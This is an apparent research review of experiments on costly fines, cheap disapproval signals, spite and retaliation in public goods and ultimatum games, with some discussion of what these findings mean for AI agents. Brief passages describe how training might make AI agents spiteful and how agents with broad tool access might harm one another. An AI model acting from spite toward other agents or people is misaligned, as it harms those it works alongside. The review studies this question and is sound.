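# Cheap signals, costly sanctions and spiteful penalties between AI agents

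## What are costly sanctions, cheap signals and spiteful penalties?

When several AI agents share a task or a resource, one can take more than its share. Suppose four agents share a budget of computing time, and one sees in the usage log that another has spent joint hours on its own jobs. The system's designers may let it fine the offender by giving up some of its own hours to cancel a larger number of the offender's. They may also let it send the offender a complaint or tell the other two agents what happened. A fine leaves both agents with fewer hours, while a complaint takes only a few lines of text.

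The question is whether agents that can send cheap signals impose fewer fines, and above all whether they impose fewer out of revenge or spite. The idea comes from economics and psychology laboratories, where experimenters let people express disapproval and measured how much they still paid to punish. No experiment seems to have tested the whole idea on AI agents, so the evidence comes from separate studies of people, of agents built on language models, and of agents that learn together by trial and error. Researchers use "cheap", "spiteful" and "retaliation" in more than one sense, so comparing these studies takes some care.

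### The public goods game

Much of this research uses the public goods game (also called the voluntary contributions mechanism). Four players each receive 20 tokens and choose how many to put in a shared pot, keeping the rest. Every token in the pot pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four, whether or not they contributed. Contributing a token therefore produces 1.6 tokens for the group but leaves the contributor 0.6 worse off, whatever the others do. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran the game with these numbers on students in 16 places around the world.

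In the version with sanctions, a second stage follows. The players see what each of the others contributed and may send them deduction points. Each point costs its sender c tokens and removes h tokens from its target, so that a player ends the round with:

payoff = 20 − own contribution + 0.4 × total contributions − c × points sent − h × points received

Without sanctions, if all four players contribute everything, the pot holds 80 tokens and each player earns 32. If nobody contributes, each keeps 20. If one player free-rides while the other three contribute everything, the pot holds 60 and pays 24 to each player. The contributors end with 24 and the free rider with 44.

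Suppose one contributor now sends the free rider 10 points, with c = 1 and h = 3. The contributor pays 10 tokens and falls to 14, while the free rider loses 30 and also falls to 14. The fine closes the gap between them but cuts the group's total from 116 tokens to 76, less than the 80 the four players would have had if nobody had contributed. The group can recover that loss only through higher contributions in later rounds.

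A smaller fine would have removed the temptation. Free-riding gained the offender 12 tokens (44 instead of 32), so four points cancel the gain and a fifth makes contributing the better choice, if the offender expects the same fine next time. The other five points destroy another 20 tokens between the two players and aren't needed for deterrence. Dickinson and Masclet (2014) suspected that anger at free riders leads people to punish more than deterrence requires. In *Emotion Venting and Punishment in Public Good Experiments*, they asked whether another outlet for that anger would reduce the excess punishment.

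Standard theory predicts no fines. A player who cares only about its own tokens will not spend any to punish others in the last round, because there is no later round in which the fine could benefit it. The other players can foresee this and ignore the threat of a fine, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round in turn. So when players do punish, either they care about something besides their own tokens or they have not reasoned this way.

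The ratio h/c, here 3, is the harm-to-cost ratio, and it varies widely between experiments. *Driving Forces Behind Informal Sanctions* (Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher, 2005) used ratios from 1 to 3⅓, while *Communicating emotions, but not expressing them privately, reduces moral punishment* (Philippsen, Mieth and colleagues, 2023) let people remove ten cents for each cent they spent. Some designs have no fixed ratio. In *Monetary and Non-Monetary Punishment in the Voluntary Contributions Mechanism* (Masclet, Noussair and colleagues, 2003), each point of a fine took ten per cent of the target's earnings from the first stage, so targets who had earned more lost more per point. Because the ratio varies, raw point counts from different experiments are hard to compare.

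### Two senses of "cheap"

A penalty can be cheap to send, harmless to receive, or both. Ordinary complaints are often both.

| Type | Cost to the sender (c) | Loss to the target (h) | Example among AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costly sanction | Above zero | Above zero | An agent gives up one hour of computing time to cancel three of another's |
| Free penalty | Close to zero | Above zero | An agent files a report that gets a rival removed |
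| Symbolic sanction | Close to zero | Zero | An agent sends a disapproval score that changes no allowance |

A free penalty is a costly sanction with c close to zero and h unchanged. The sender's budget then no longer limits the damage, so this kind of channel is easy to abuse. In a symbolic sanction, both c and h are zero. The standard example is the disapproval points in Masclet and colleagues' experiment, where players could give each other between zero and ten points for free, with no effect on anyone's earnings.

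"Harmless" here refers only to payoffs. A person may feel ashamed of receiving ten disapproval points and contribute more to avoid them. Masclet and colleagues discuss shame as one reason such points might work. It is far from obvious that a program has anything that plays the role of shame.

Gossip is hard to classify in this scheme. Telling a third agent about an offence takes nothing from the offender, but the listener may then refuse to cooperate, which does harm the offender. The classification depends on whether the loss follows from the message itself or from somebody's later decision. If the system suspends any agent after a single report, the report is a penalty that the sender can impose without losing anything, even if the designers think of it as a message.

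### Who receives the signal

A cheap signal can go to the offender, to third parties, or to nobody, and how it could work depends on who receives it. The experiments with people include all three cases.

In the experiment by Masclet and colleagues, players sent disapproval points to the players who had earned them. Xiao and Houser (2005), *Emotion expression in human punishment behavior*, used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other either accepts or rejects the offer, leaving both with nothing if they reject it. Rejection works as a costly penalty for a stingy offer, and some responders could also send the proposer a written message. Such a message might change what the offender does next. It might also serve the purpose of the penalty, if that purpose was to let the offender know that the sender disapproved.

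*Gossip Versus Punishment* (Wu, Balliet and Van Lange, 2016) defines gossip as the exchange of positive or negative information about absent people, so praise counts too. In the study, participants could write notes about fellow group members to those members' future partners. The prospect of such a note gives everyone a reason to behave well, since a bad reputation may hurt them later.

The third possibility is a private self-report. Dickinson and Masclet had some participants rate their anger, joy and surprise at each group member's contribution, and type messages that they knew the software would never deliver. A private report cannot discipline anybody, so it could lower punishment only through its effect on the sender. The old idea of catharsis is that people who vent their anger have less of it left to act on. An AI agent's equivalent would be a log entry that no other agent reads.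 Philippsen and colleagues directly compared delivered and private reports by sending one group's emotion ratings to the offending partner and keeping another group's ratings private.

### Replacing the fine or adding to it

An experimenter can offer cheap signals instead of costly sanctions or alongside them. Masclet and colleagues took the first approach. For ten rounds, some groups could issue fines, while others could only send disapproval points. This comparison tests whether disapproval alone can sustain contributions. It can't show whether disapproval makes people fine less, because the groups with disapproval points couldn't issue fines.

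To test whether a cheap signal changes how much people fine each other, the experimenter has to keep the fine available. One group gets fines alone, another gets fines plus the signal, and the experimenter compares how much each group fines. Noussair and Tucker's *Combining monetary and social sanctions to promote cooperation* (2005) tests the two kinds of sanction together and compares the combination with each kind alone. Wu and colleagues ran four conditions, with gossip, punishment, both or neither. Their design allows a replacement comparison (gossip against punishment) and an addition comparison (both against punishment alone), and the two can easily give different results.

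Even with the right comparison, a fall in fines is ambiguous. The signal may have made players less willing to fine a given offence, or it may have raised contributions and so left fewer offences to fine. Philippsen and colleagues ruled out the second explanation by programming the partners in advance, so that half of them defected whatever the participant did or wrote. They used the Prisoner's Dilemma, a two-player game related to the public goods game, in which each player does better by defecting but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. Delay may also reduce fines, because writing about feelings takes time and anger fades, so Dickinson and Masclet included groups that waited five minutes before punishing. Waiting does not calm a language model, but a prompt that asks it to comment before acting gives it more text to reason from, and a fair test would need a control for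 that.

### Spite and the motives that resemble it

Spite is a motive, and the act alone does not reveal it. The definition closest to the present question comes from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing extreme suffering caused by advanced AI. *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, by Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, defines an agent as spiteful if, at least under some conditions, it is intrinsically motivated to frustrate other agents' preferences. Such an agent values the harm itself, whatever else the harm may bring. The definition covers a general taste for harming others, hostility to a particular group, and vengefulness, meaning a desire to harm those who seem to have wronged the agent or broken a norm. The paper distinguishes vengefulness from punishing norm-breakers for instrumental reasons, and it lists several ways training could produce spite,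 such as rewarding agents for outranking one another.

One could fairly object that it is unclear what it means for a program to value anything. Taylor, in *Measurement Research Agenda*, also written for the Center, gives a behavioural answer. A system prefers a consequence if, across a wide range of contexts, including ones unlike its training, it chooses the actions it believes make that consequence more likely. On this view, a single harsh fine is very weak evidence of what a system values.

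Economists tend to define spite more narrowly. For Falk and colleagues, a spiteful player dislikes other people's gains regardless of whether those people behaved fairly, and one form of spite is the wish to widen the payoff gap. At c = 1 and h = 3, the free rider with 44 tokens can send five points to a contributor with 24, leaving them with 39 and 9. This costs the free rider five tokens and widens the gap from 20 to 30. If h is also 1, the same five points leave them with 39 and 19, and the gap stays at 20. A player who wants a wider gap then has no reason to pay, but one who simply wants the other to lose still might. Falk and colleagues reserve "retaliation" for the desire to harm those who acted unfairly, which Macé and colleagues would count as vengefulness and therefore as spite. A working definition that covers both accounts is that a penalty is spiteful if its sender wants the target's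 loss for its own sake, or to widen a payoff gap, and is not trying to change behaviour.

Unlike a plain desire to harm, deterrence aims to change behaviour. Its sender punishes, or threatens to, because of what others may do later. The cleanest way to separate the two motives is to hide the penalty, because people can't learn from a loss they never hear about. In Crockett, Özdemir and Fehr (2014), *The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence*, people could pay to reduce the payoff of a player who had returned none of the money entrusted to him. The player would only sometimes learn of the punishment. In other rounds a computer had decided how much to return, so no one was to blame. Crockett and colleagues could treat any punishment in those rounds as a reaction to the payoffs themselves, whether from spite or from dislike of inequality.

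Retaliation, in its everyday sense, means harming someone in response to being harmed. Researchers also call it counter-punishment when it is a response to a sanction. Many experiments deliberately make it difficult. Herrmann and colleagues did not tell participants who had punished them, and Dickinson and Masclet reshuffled the players' identifying letters every round, so anyone who wanted revenge had to guess who had punished them. High contributors are the natural guess because they are the most likely to punish free riders.

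This is one route to antisocial punishment, Herrmann and colleagues' term for punishing someone who contributed as much as the punisher or more. The term describes a pattern in the data without specifying the motive. Studies also define it differently. Herrmann and colleagues include cases where two players who both gave nothing punish each other, whereas Philippsen and colleagues call punishment after mutual defection "hypocritical" and reserve "antisocial" for defectors who punish cooperators.

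A single act can fit several of these descriptions. Suppose a free rider receives a fine in round three and assigns punishment points to the highest contributor in round four. The contributions alone make this punishment antisocial, because the target gave more than the punisher. The other descriptions depend on the free rider's motive, which the record of the game doesn't show. The punishment is retaliation if the earlier fine prompted it, and also deterrence if the free rider hopes to prevent another fine. It is spiteful if the free rider just wants the contributor to lose.

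### Two kinds of AI agent

A large language model is a program trained on a large amount of text to continue whatever text it receives. A language-model agent adds software that describes a situation to the model in words and turns its reply into an action. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) prints the prompts for the game above. In the prompt, the model is participant P1 and has put 10 tokens in the pot, while members A, B and C have put in 14, 8 and 11. It may assign each of them up to ten points. Each point costs the model one token and the target three, and the targets will not know who assigned them. The model replies with three numbers, which another piece of code extracts. Its parameters stay fixed throughout the game, so it has access to earlier rounds only through the history that the software pastes into the next prompt. Adding a cheap channel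 to such an experiment can take no more than a few extra sentences in the prompt. Their wording may matter, so Teo ran the same sanction under four different names. Other agents can take a much wider range of actions. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira et al., 2026) describes six agents that were put on a live chat server for two weeks with email accounts, lasting file storage and unrestricted access to a command line. Such agents can complain or gossip in ordinary messages, and they may find ways to harm one another that no designer labelled as a fine.

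In multi-agent reinforcement learning, each agent has a policy, a rule that maps what it observes to the probability of each action. The policy usually starts out close to random. The agents play many thousands of rounds, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts every policy so that actions followed by high reward become more likely. Because all the agents change at once, each one's environment keeps changing. In a public goods game, the payoff formula serves as the reward. Sending a fine immediately lowers the sender's reward, so agents keep doing it only if it raises their reward by more later, or if the designers add a further reward for it. A disapproval signal does not itself change any reward. A language model has been trained on many examples of people scolding one another, so it can treat the signal as a complaint from the first round. To an untrained learner, the signal is an arbitrary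 number that gains meaning only if the agents' later behaviour starts to depend on it.

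## Why do people impose spiteful penalties, and does the price matter?

Some players pay to punish people who contributed fully to the shared pot. In a repeated game this could be revenge for an earlier fine, so isolating spite requires a game in which nobody has yet fined anybody. Falk and colleagues ran such a game. Experiments that offer only fines can't show whether a cheap signal would replace them, but they do show what people want from a fine, and therefore what a signal would have to provide to replace it.

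### Penalties that widen a lead

In Zurich, 213 students played a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma once, anonymously. Each player earned 36 tokens if all three cooperated and 20 if all three defected. A lone defector earned 44 and left the two cooperators with 24 each. In a second stage, each player could pay to take up to 25 tokens from either of the others. Before learning what the others had done, players stated how much they would take in each possible case.

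In the high-sanction condition (120 students), each token spent on punishment took 2.5 tokens from a defector or 3⅓ from a cooperator. In the low-sanction condition (93 students), it took one token from either. Falk and colleagues made cooperators cheaper to punish in the high-sanction condition because some theories of fairness assume that players compare their earnings only with the group's total or average, and such players would always punish whoever is cheaper to punish. The table gives the share of each type who punished.

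| Who punished whom | High-sanction condition | Low-sanction condition |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperators punished defectors | 68.5% | 59.6% |
| Cooperators punished cooperators | 6.8% | 0% |
| Defectors punished defectors | 40.4% | 2.2% |
| Defectors punished cooperators | 34.0% | 0% |

Sixteen of the 47 defectors in the high-sanction condition punished cooperators. In the low-sanction condition, none of the 46 defectors did, and only one of them punished anybody. Most cooperators still punished defectors in the low-sanction condition. Those who did took an average of 8.0 tokens from a defector, compared with 8.3 in the high-sanction condition, even though the same harm cost them about 2.5 times as much.

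The defectors stopped because penalties no longer widened their lead. A sender who is ahead of the target extends that lead by h − c per point. At a ratio of 3, and ignoring the 25-token cap, ten points from the lone defector on 44 to a cooperator on 24 would double the lead from 20 to 40. At a ratio of 1, the lead would stay at 20 and the defector would be ten tokens poorer.

The same subtraction applies to cooperators, who start with lower payoffs. Each point of their fines narrows the gap by h − c, so at a ratio of 1 the gap stays the same. A cooperator who only disliked inequality would therefore also have stopped punishing, but about 60 per cent of cooperators still punished. Falk and colleagues conclude that these people mainly wanted to hurt those who had acted unfairly.

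Results from other experiments conflict on what victims want. *Human punishment is motivated by inequity aversion, not a desire for reciprocity* (Raihani and McAuliffe, 2012) found that people punished cheats only when the cheating left the victim worse off than the cheat. *Human punishment is not primarily motivated by inequality* (Marczyk, 2017) found that people responded mainly to losses and did not reliably punish inequality that arose without a loss to anyone.

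Three other explanations for the defectors' behaviour fit the evidence less well than spite, but a fourth is harder to exclude. The defectors had received no earlier fine, so they weren't avenging one. If they had been striking at people they expected to punish them, they should have singled out cooperators, but they punished other defectors about as often. Careless mistakes would have continued at the higher price. The fourth explanation is that defectors disliked other people's gains without caring about the gap between those gains and their own. Taking a token from a cooperator cost more than three times as much in the low-sanction condition, and they may have found it too expensive. The gap account predicts no punishment by defectors in that condition, and there was none, but with only 46 defectors a strong reaction to price could have produced the same result.

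Asking people to plan for every case may also have inflated the amount of spite. In another test at the high-sanction ratios, 102 other students responded to choices their partners had actually made. Only 4 of the 23 defectors (17 per cent) punished cooperators, compared with 34 per cent when people planned for every case.

A symbolic sanction, such as a complaint, leaves the lead unchanged, so a player who wants a bigger lead has no reason to send one instead of a fine. If the system still offers fines at a ratio of 3, they remain as attractive to this player as before. To remove the incentive, the designer has to lower the ratio to 1 or withdraw the fine. A free penalty strengthens the incentive, because it extends the lead by the full h. A complaint may still satisfy a player whose motive for fining others is to be heard.

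The break-even ratio of 1 assumes that the sender compares itself with one particular rival. If it cares instead about its lead over the average of everyone else, the break-even ratio in a group of n players is n − 1, because a point costs the sender c and lowers that average by only h/(n − 1). With four players and a ratio of 3, a point therefore increases the sender's lead over the player it fines but leaves its lead over the group average unchanged.

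### What other price experiments add

If a ratio of 1 removes the motive to widen gaps, a designer might want to set every fine at that ratio. *A Comparative Statics Analysis of Punishment in Public-Good Experiments* (Nikiforakis and Normann, 2005) provides the best evidence on the downsides of doing so. Groups of four played the public goods game for ten rounds, at ratios from 1 to 4 or without fines, with six groups in each version.

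| Harm-to-cost ratio | Average contribution (of 20) | Points bought | Tokens taken from targets | Average earnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fines | 4.7 | – | – | 22.8 |
| 1 | 8.1 | 300 | 300 | 22.3 |
| 2 | 11.8 | 256 | 512 | 23.9 |
| 3 | 15.9 | 202 | 606 | 26.2 |
| 4 | 17.0 | 102 | 408 | 28.1 |

At a ratio of 1, fines raised contributions a little but cost more than the gain, so groups earned slightly less than groups without fines. Only ratios of 3 and 4 made groups significantly richer. So a ratio of 1 weakens the gap motive, but it also makes fines a poor way to deter free riders.

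People bought more punishment points at a ratio of 1 than at any other ratio, partly because there were more free riders to punish. This fits Falk and colleagues' finding that cooperators kept punishing when they could no longer close the payoff gap. Nikiforakis and Normann do not count the punishment of high contributors separately, so we can't confirm from their data that it disappears at this ratio.

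In Falk and colleagues' experiment, people knew the punishment ratio when they chose whether to cooperate, so the cooperators in the two conditions may have been different kinds of people. Weber, Weisel and Gächter (2018) avoided this problem in *Dispositional free riders do not free ride on punishment*. Their 272 participants played a public goods game once, and each learned only after contributing whether their own fines would work at a ratio of 3 or 1, so both groups contributed under the same conditions.

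The result contradicts one finding by Falk and colleagues, that people spent more on punishment when the ratio was lower. Weber and colleagues first asked participants how much they would give for every possible average contribution by the others. Conditional cooperators gave more when others gave more, and free riders gave nothing regardless. To punish people who had contributed less than they had, both types spent an average of 1.19 units at a ratio of 3. At a ratio of 1, conditional cooperators spent 0.56 and free riders 0.68. Spending roughly halved, and because each unit also did a third of the damage, the harm fell much further.

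The two types also did not differ significantly in how much they punished people who had given at least as much as they had. This makes it harder to think of free riders as the spiteful ones. But many of Weber and colleagues' free riders contributed once they faced possible fines, whereas Falk and colleagues' defectors had defected despite that threat and may have been a more hostile group. The comparison is between types of people, not prices, so it doesn't test whether antisocial punishment vanishes at a ratio of 1. The evidence that it does seems to come mainly from Falk and colleagues' experiment, which had fewer than a hundred defectors.

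Price may also matter less than other features of the setting. Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025), in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, varied 14 features at once, including the cost and impact of punishment, across 360 versions of the game with 7,100 participants. Punishment reliably raised contributions. Its effect on group earnings, measured against what full cooperation would have produced, ranged from a 44 per cent loss to a 43 per cent gain. Whether players could chat was the best predictor of that effect, and price is not among the six features that Alsobay and colleagues name as most predictive. However, they measured group earnings, and some people can still punish out of spite in settings where punishment raises those earnings.

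### Hitting back

Retaliation doesn't depend on being able to widen a payoff gap. *Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Goods Games* (Nikiforakis, 2004) added a third stage to the usual contribution and punishment stages. Players who had received punishment points saw how many each group member had sent them, and could buy points at the same prices against the members who had punished them. Players who hadn't received any points couldn't act in this stage, so nobody could delay a first punishment until the target could no longer retaliate.

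In groups that changed every round, players hit back after a quarter of the 136 sanctions. More than half of these replies used exactly as many points as the original sanction, and 13 per cent used more. Average contributions in the three sessions ranged from 2.5 to 6.8 tokens out of 20, compared with 10.4 in a control session where players could punish but not hit back. Nikiforakis's journal version, *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games* (2008), also reports that players hit back after about a quarter of punishments. Cooperators became less willing to punish free riders, cooperation broke down, and groups earned less than groups with no punishment. Some of the replies looked like revenge and some like strategy, since hitting back may discourage the next fine.

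In *The Importance of Emotions for the Effectiveness of Social Punishment*, Hopfensitz and Reuben let players keep punishing each other beyond a single round of replies. In their two-player game, the first mover has 150 points and can send 50 of them to the second mover, who has 100. The experimenter multiplies the 50 by six, and the second mover then returns 150, 50 or nothing. After that, the first mover can give up one point to remove four from the second mover, who can reply at the same rate. The exchange continues until one of them declines to punish or has no points left.

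First movers punished 68 per cent of returns below 150. Of the second movers they punished, 40 per cent retaliated, and 56 per cent of the first movers who then had another chance to punish did so. Thirteen of the punished second movers still had at least as much as the first mover when they decided whether to retaliate, and seven of them retaliated. These seven had no shortfall to make up, but at four to one, retaliation also widened any lead. Either revenge or rivalry could therefore explain their choice.

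These exchanges raised the real price of punishment. Removing a point from the other player nominally cost a quarter of a point, but it cost first movers 0.40 once losses from retaliation were included. Retaliating cost second movers about 1.01 per point removed, because first movers often punished them again. That is roughly the one-to-one price at which Falk and colleagues' defectors stopped punishing, though angry people may not have foreseen being punished again.

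The size of the fines also suggests anger. A first mover who got 50 points back had 150, while the second mover had 350. Taking 100 from the second mover would have cancelled the gain from returning 50 instead of 150, but 81 per cent of the first movers who punished in this position took more than they needed to make selfishness unprofitable. Each punishment point closed the gap between the two players by three, so 67 of them, which take about 267 from the second mover, would have made the two equal. Of the same first movers, 31 per cent took more than 267.

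Hopfensitz and Reuben also asked players to rate their emotions before each decision. Second movers got angry when fined, even if they had returned little. But angry second movers retaliated mainly when they felt no guilt, and significantly less often when they felt guilty. The guilt came from having behaved selfishly, and the fine did not increase it. Hopfensitz and Reuben estimate that retaliation would have been 70 per cent more frequent if the guilty players had acted like the others. These comparisons use small groups, but they suggest that whether a fine ends a dispute depends on whether the person fined already feels in the wrong.

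Self-reported feelings are weak evidence of motive. Kamei and Tabero (2025) observed people's reasoning more directly in *Motivations behind Peer-to-Peer (Counter-)Punishment in Public Goods Games*. Each player was a team of three people who discussed every decision in a chat window, and two coders classified the reasons in the chat logs. Only emotional reasons predicted counter-punishment. Players who had punished low contributors also suffered about as much counter-punishment as players who had punished high contributors.

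The target's beliefs about the sender may matter more. Muñoz-Herrera and Nikiforakis (2020), in *Experimental Evidence Shows That Negative Motive Attribution Drives Counter-Punishment*, conclude that people want to hit back because they attribute bad motives to whoever punished them. If they are right, a short explanation sent with a fine might prevent some revenge, even if it did not reduce the first fine.

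The option to counter-punish doesn't always lower cooperation. It did not in *Counter-Punishment, Communication, and Cooperation among Partners*, where players kept the same identifier throughout, so everyone could follow who did what from round to round. Groups that could communicate contributed and earned more, whether or not they had that option.

### Punishing contributors in sixteen places

Herrmann and colleagues measured antisocial punishment, meaning punishment of people who gave as much as the punisher or more, among 1,120 students in 16 places. The students played for ten rounds in fixed groups of four, and each token spent on punishment took three from the person punished. In Boston, antisocial punishment was rare and average contributions reached 18 tokens out of 20. In Athens and Muscat it was common, and contributions averaged 5.7 and 9.9. Across the 16 places, the rank correlation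 between antisocial punishment and contributions was −0.90. In five of them, the option to punish did not significantly raise contributions.

Culture could explain both numbers, but the pattern also holds between groups in the same place. Comparing groups with similar first-round contributions, Herrmann and colleagues found that each extra point of average antisocial punishment was associated with about 1.3 fewer tokens contributed in later rounds. Each extra point of punishment aimed at lower contributors was associated with about half a token more. Antisocial punishment was also harsher in countries where the rule of law was weak and where people were more tolerant of tax evasion and fare dodging.

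Herrmann and colleagues looked for revenge by checking whether people who received more punishment in one round gave more in the next to people who had contributed at least as much as they had. Anyone seeking revenge had to guess who had punished them. The link appeared across all 16 places combined. Within individual places, it was clear in seven, weak in two and not statistically significant in the other seven.

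Revenge is therefore a likely motive, but there may be others. At a ratio of 3, punishing a high contributor also improves the punisher's relative position, which would attract competitive people. Some may resent a generous player for making them look bad, and Weber and colleagues' free riders did report more anger than conditional cooperators at people who had given more than themselves. Others may punish anyone who departs from what the group usually does. Some punishers may even have meant to help. For example, a player who gave 5 tokens and fines another who gave 8 may want both of them to give more. In most places, people punished high contributors less the more those contributors had given, which fits that explanation.

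People may also punish to gain status. In *Exploring the Motivations for Punishment*, participants from India punished both partners who had stolen from them and partners who hadn't, and they punished more when the theft left them with less than their partner. This fits a desire to dominate better than a desire for revenge, because people seeking revenge would not have punished partners who hadn't stolen.

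Some players also fine contributors by mistake, because they misread the list of contributions or assign points to the wrong person. A single mistaken fine looks the same as a vengeful or competitive one, but mistakes can happen without an earlier fine or a ratio above 1, so they should occur at any price.

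## Does expressing disapproval sustain cooperation and reduce punishment among people?

If some people fine free riders mainly to express disapproval, letting them express it at no charge should replace some of the fines. Disapproval alone might also get free riders to contribute, so that a group needs fewer fines. These claims need separate tests, because people who have vented their anger may fine less, and contributions may then fall.

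### Disapproval instead of fines

Masclet and colleagues tested whether disapproval works by itself. Students at Purdue University and in Lyon played 30 rounds of the public goods game in fixed groups of four. Nobody could sanction anybody in rounds 1–10 or 21–30. In rounds 11–20, members of twelve groups could fine each other, while members of eleven groups could only send each other disapproval points.

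In the groups that got fines after the first ten rounds, players' average contribution rose from 6.0 tokens out of 20 in those rounds to 11.1 in the next ten. In the groups that got disapproval points instead, it rose from 6.6 to 9.0, so disapproval raised contributions about half as much as fines did. Both increases probably understate the effect of the sanctions, because contributions usually decline without them.

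The two kinds of sanction raised contributions about equally for the first five rounds. Then the groups with fines began to contribute more than the others, and by round 20 they were contributing significantly more. Once the sanctions ended, contributions fell in all 23 groups, to similar levels, so neither kind created a lasting habit of contributing.

Disapproval did better on earnings at first. In rounds 11–15, all eleven groups with disapproval points earned more than they had in the opening rounds of the blocks without sanctions. Only six of the twelve groups with fines did, because the fines used up so many tokens. By rounds 16–20, the groups with fines had caught up. Over the ten rounds, groups with disapproval contributed less than groups with fines but earned no less. This probably wouldn't hold over fifty rounds, because the groups with fines were contributing more and fining less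 as time went on.

Under fines, players who received even one point tended to contribute more in the next round. Under disapproval, they tended to do so only if they had received more than 15 of the 30 possible points. Each player could give another at most ten, so at least two of the other three had to object. Masclet and colleagues suggest that people respond to a complaint when they can see that others share it. If so, a lone player who sends disapproval points out of malice would have little effect. The researchers only conjecture that the points changed later contributions, because something else that goes along with receiving many points could have caused the change.

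Masclet and colleagues also found that when players could fine, low contributors were more likely than others to punish high contributors, and above-average contributors who were fined tended to give less afterwards. They found little sign of either pattern with disapproval points. Their explanation is that some players are spiteful and have no use for a point that takes nothing from its target. This agrees with Falk and colleagues' finding that defectors stopped punishing when a penalty no longer widened their lead. But the groups using disapproval points had no option to fine, so the experiment leaves open whether spiteful players would have kept fining if they could do both.

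In three more sessions, the software reshuffled the groups every round from round 11, so that nobody met the same person twice in a row. Players with disapproval points then gave 5.0 tokens, compared with 9.0 in fixed groups. Much of the benefit seems to depend on players meeting again. However, the points and the reshuffling began at the same time, so the low figure doesn't prove that disapproval has no effect on strangers.

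A later experiment gives more reason to doubt that the effect lasts. Noussair, Tucker and colleagues (2023), in *The Role of Emotions in Public Goods Games*, repeated the comparison with 92 participants in New Zealand, using software that reads emotions from facial expressions. Without sanctions, average contributions fell from about 9 tokens to about 3 over ten rounds. With fines, they rose from about 11 to between 14 and 15. With disapproval points, they also started high but began to fall in the third round, and ended between the levels reached with fines and without sanctions.

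Meanwhile, the players' disapproval rose from about 30 per cent of the maximum as contributions fell. Since the points were free, players could keep raising the scores they gave, and a high score becomes less informative once everyone is sending them. Noussair and colleagues also found that receiving more points did not predict a larger contribution in the next round, once they allowed for how far the player had been from the group average. This conflicts with what Masclet and colleagues saw. Perhaps the prospect of disapproval raises contributions more than receiving it does.

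According to Noussair and colleagues' review, Noussair and Tucker found in 2005 that groups with both fines and disapproval points contributed and earned more than groups with either alone. This doesn't establish that people fined less, because the higher earnings could have come from higher contributions instead. The review also cites Mahmood and colleagues (2022), who found that disapproval has a weaker effect on teams.

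### A free message and a costly refusal

Xiao and Houser kept the costly penalty and added a free message. They ran the ultimatum game with 62 pairs of students who could not write to each other and 86 pairs in which the responder could send the proposer a note. Each pair had $20 to divide, and the proposer picked one of seven fixed splits.

Rejection is the costly penalty here. A responder who rejects an offer of $4 gives up that $4 to take $16 from the proposer, a harm-to-cost ratio of 4. The ratio is 9 for an offer of $2 and 1.5 for an offer of $8. Unlike a player imposing a fine in the public goods game, the responder can't choose the size of the penalty.

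| Offer to the responder | Harm-to-cost ratio of rejecting | Rejected, no message possible | Rejected, message possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | 9 | 5 of 6 | 3 of 4 |
| $4 | 4 | 7 of 14 | 3 of 15 |
| $8 | 1.5 | About 10% | About 10% |
| $10 or more | 1 or less | None | None |

For the two lowest offers together, the rejection rate fell from 60 to 32 per cent. The difference is based on 39 decisions and is significant only with a one-sided test (p = 0.04). A two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.08. The result is suggestive, and nearly all of the drop comes from the $4 offers.

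The message could not help the responder earn more. It reached the proposer with the decision, after the proposer had chosen the split. The two stayed anonymous and never played again, so the responder couldn't use it to bargain, threaten or build a reputation. Still, 15 of the 19 responders who received $4 or less wrote notes that independent readers classed as negative. Several took the money but still complained. One wrote, "You are lucky I'm broke!"

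Rejecting a $4 offer closes a $12 gap between the players, because both end with nothing. Accepting it and sending a rude note leaves the gap in place. If responders rejected low offers only because they disliked the gap, the chance to send a note should have made no difference. It did, so some responders apparently wanted something that a note could provide.

Xiao and Houser suggest three reasons why being able to write a note might have made responders more willing to take the money. Writing may have made them feel better, the reprimand may have felt like a satisfying punishment, or they may have wanted to take the money without seeming to accept an inferior position. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because every note both let the writer express their feelings and reached the offender.

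The proposers knew in advance that they might receive a note, but their offers were no more generous than without notes. The prospect of a scolding from a stranger may still have encouraged better offers, and proposers who expected fewer rejections may have offset this by offering less.

Wanting to be heard can't be the only reason people reject low offers. Ma, Li and colleagues (2012), in *Rejection of Unfair Offers Can Be Driven by Negative Emotions*, describe an experiment by Yamagishi and colleagues (2009) in which people rejected unfair offers even though the proposer would not hear from them and the rejection made the outcome more unequal. Ma and colleagues objected that the participants were not anonymous enough, so they may still have been protecting their reputations. They ran modified games with anonymity and concluded that negative emotions can drive rejection. If that is right,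 letting people send the proposer a message would replace only some rejections.

### Venting in private

If people fine others partly to vent their anger, giving them another way to vent should reduce fines, even if the offender never learns of it. Dickinson and Masclet tested this in the public goods game with 108 participants in Rennes, who played ten rounds in fixed groups of four. Each fining point cost the sender one token and the target three.

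Players in nine groups could fine each other as soon as they had seen the contributions. Six groups first had to wait five minutes with nothing to do. Another six rated their emotions during the wait and typed messages that the software never delivered. The last six did all of this and also assigned virtual punishment points before the wait. Nobody else saw the virtual points, and players could choose different numbers when they assigned the real ones. The table shows averages per player per round, and the points are totals across all three targets.

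| Before fining, players | Decisions with a fine | Fining points | Contribution (of 20) | Net earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did nothing | 45% | 1.62 | 13.89 | 21.95 |
| Waited | 38% | 1.15 | 15.19 | 24.51 |
| Waited and reported emotions | 28% | 1.23 | 11.60 | 22.12 |
| Assigned virtual points, waited and reported emotions | 30% | 0.67 | 9.25 | 22.87 |

People fined less in all three venting conditions, but they did not always earn much more. A fining point destroys four tokens, one from the sender and three from the target, while a contributed token adds 0.6 tokens to average earnings. Compared with players who had no outlet, those with virtual points bought 0.95 fewer fining points per round, which saved 3.8 tokens. But they also contributed 4.6 fewer tokens, which lowered their earnings by 2.8 and offset most of that saving. Players who only waited fined more than players with virtual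 points but still earned 1.6 tokens more.

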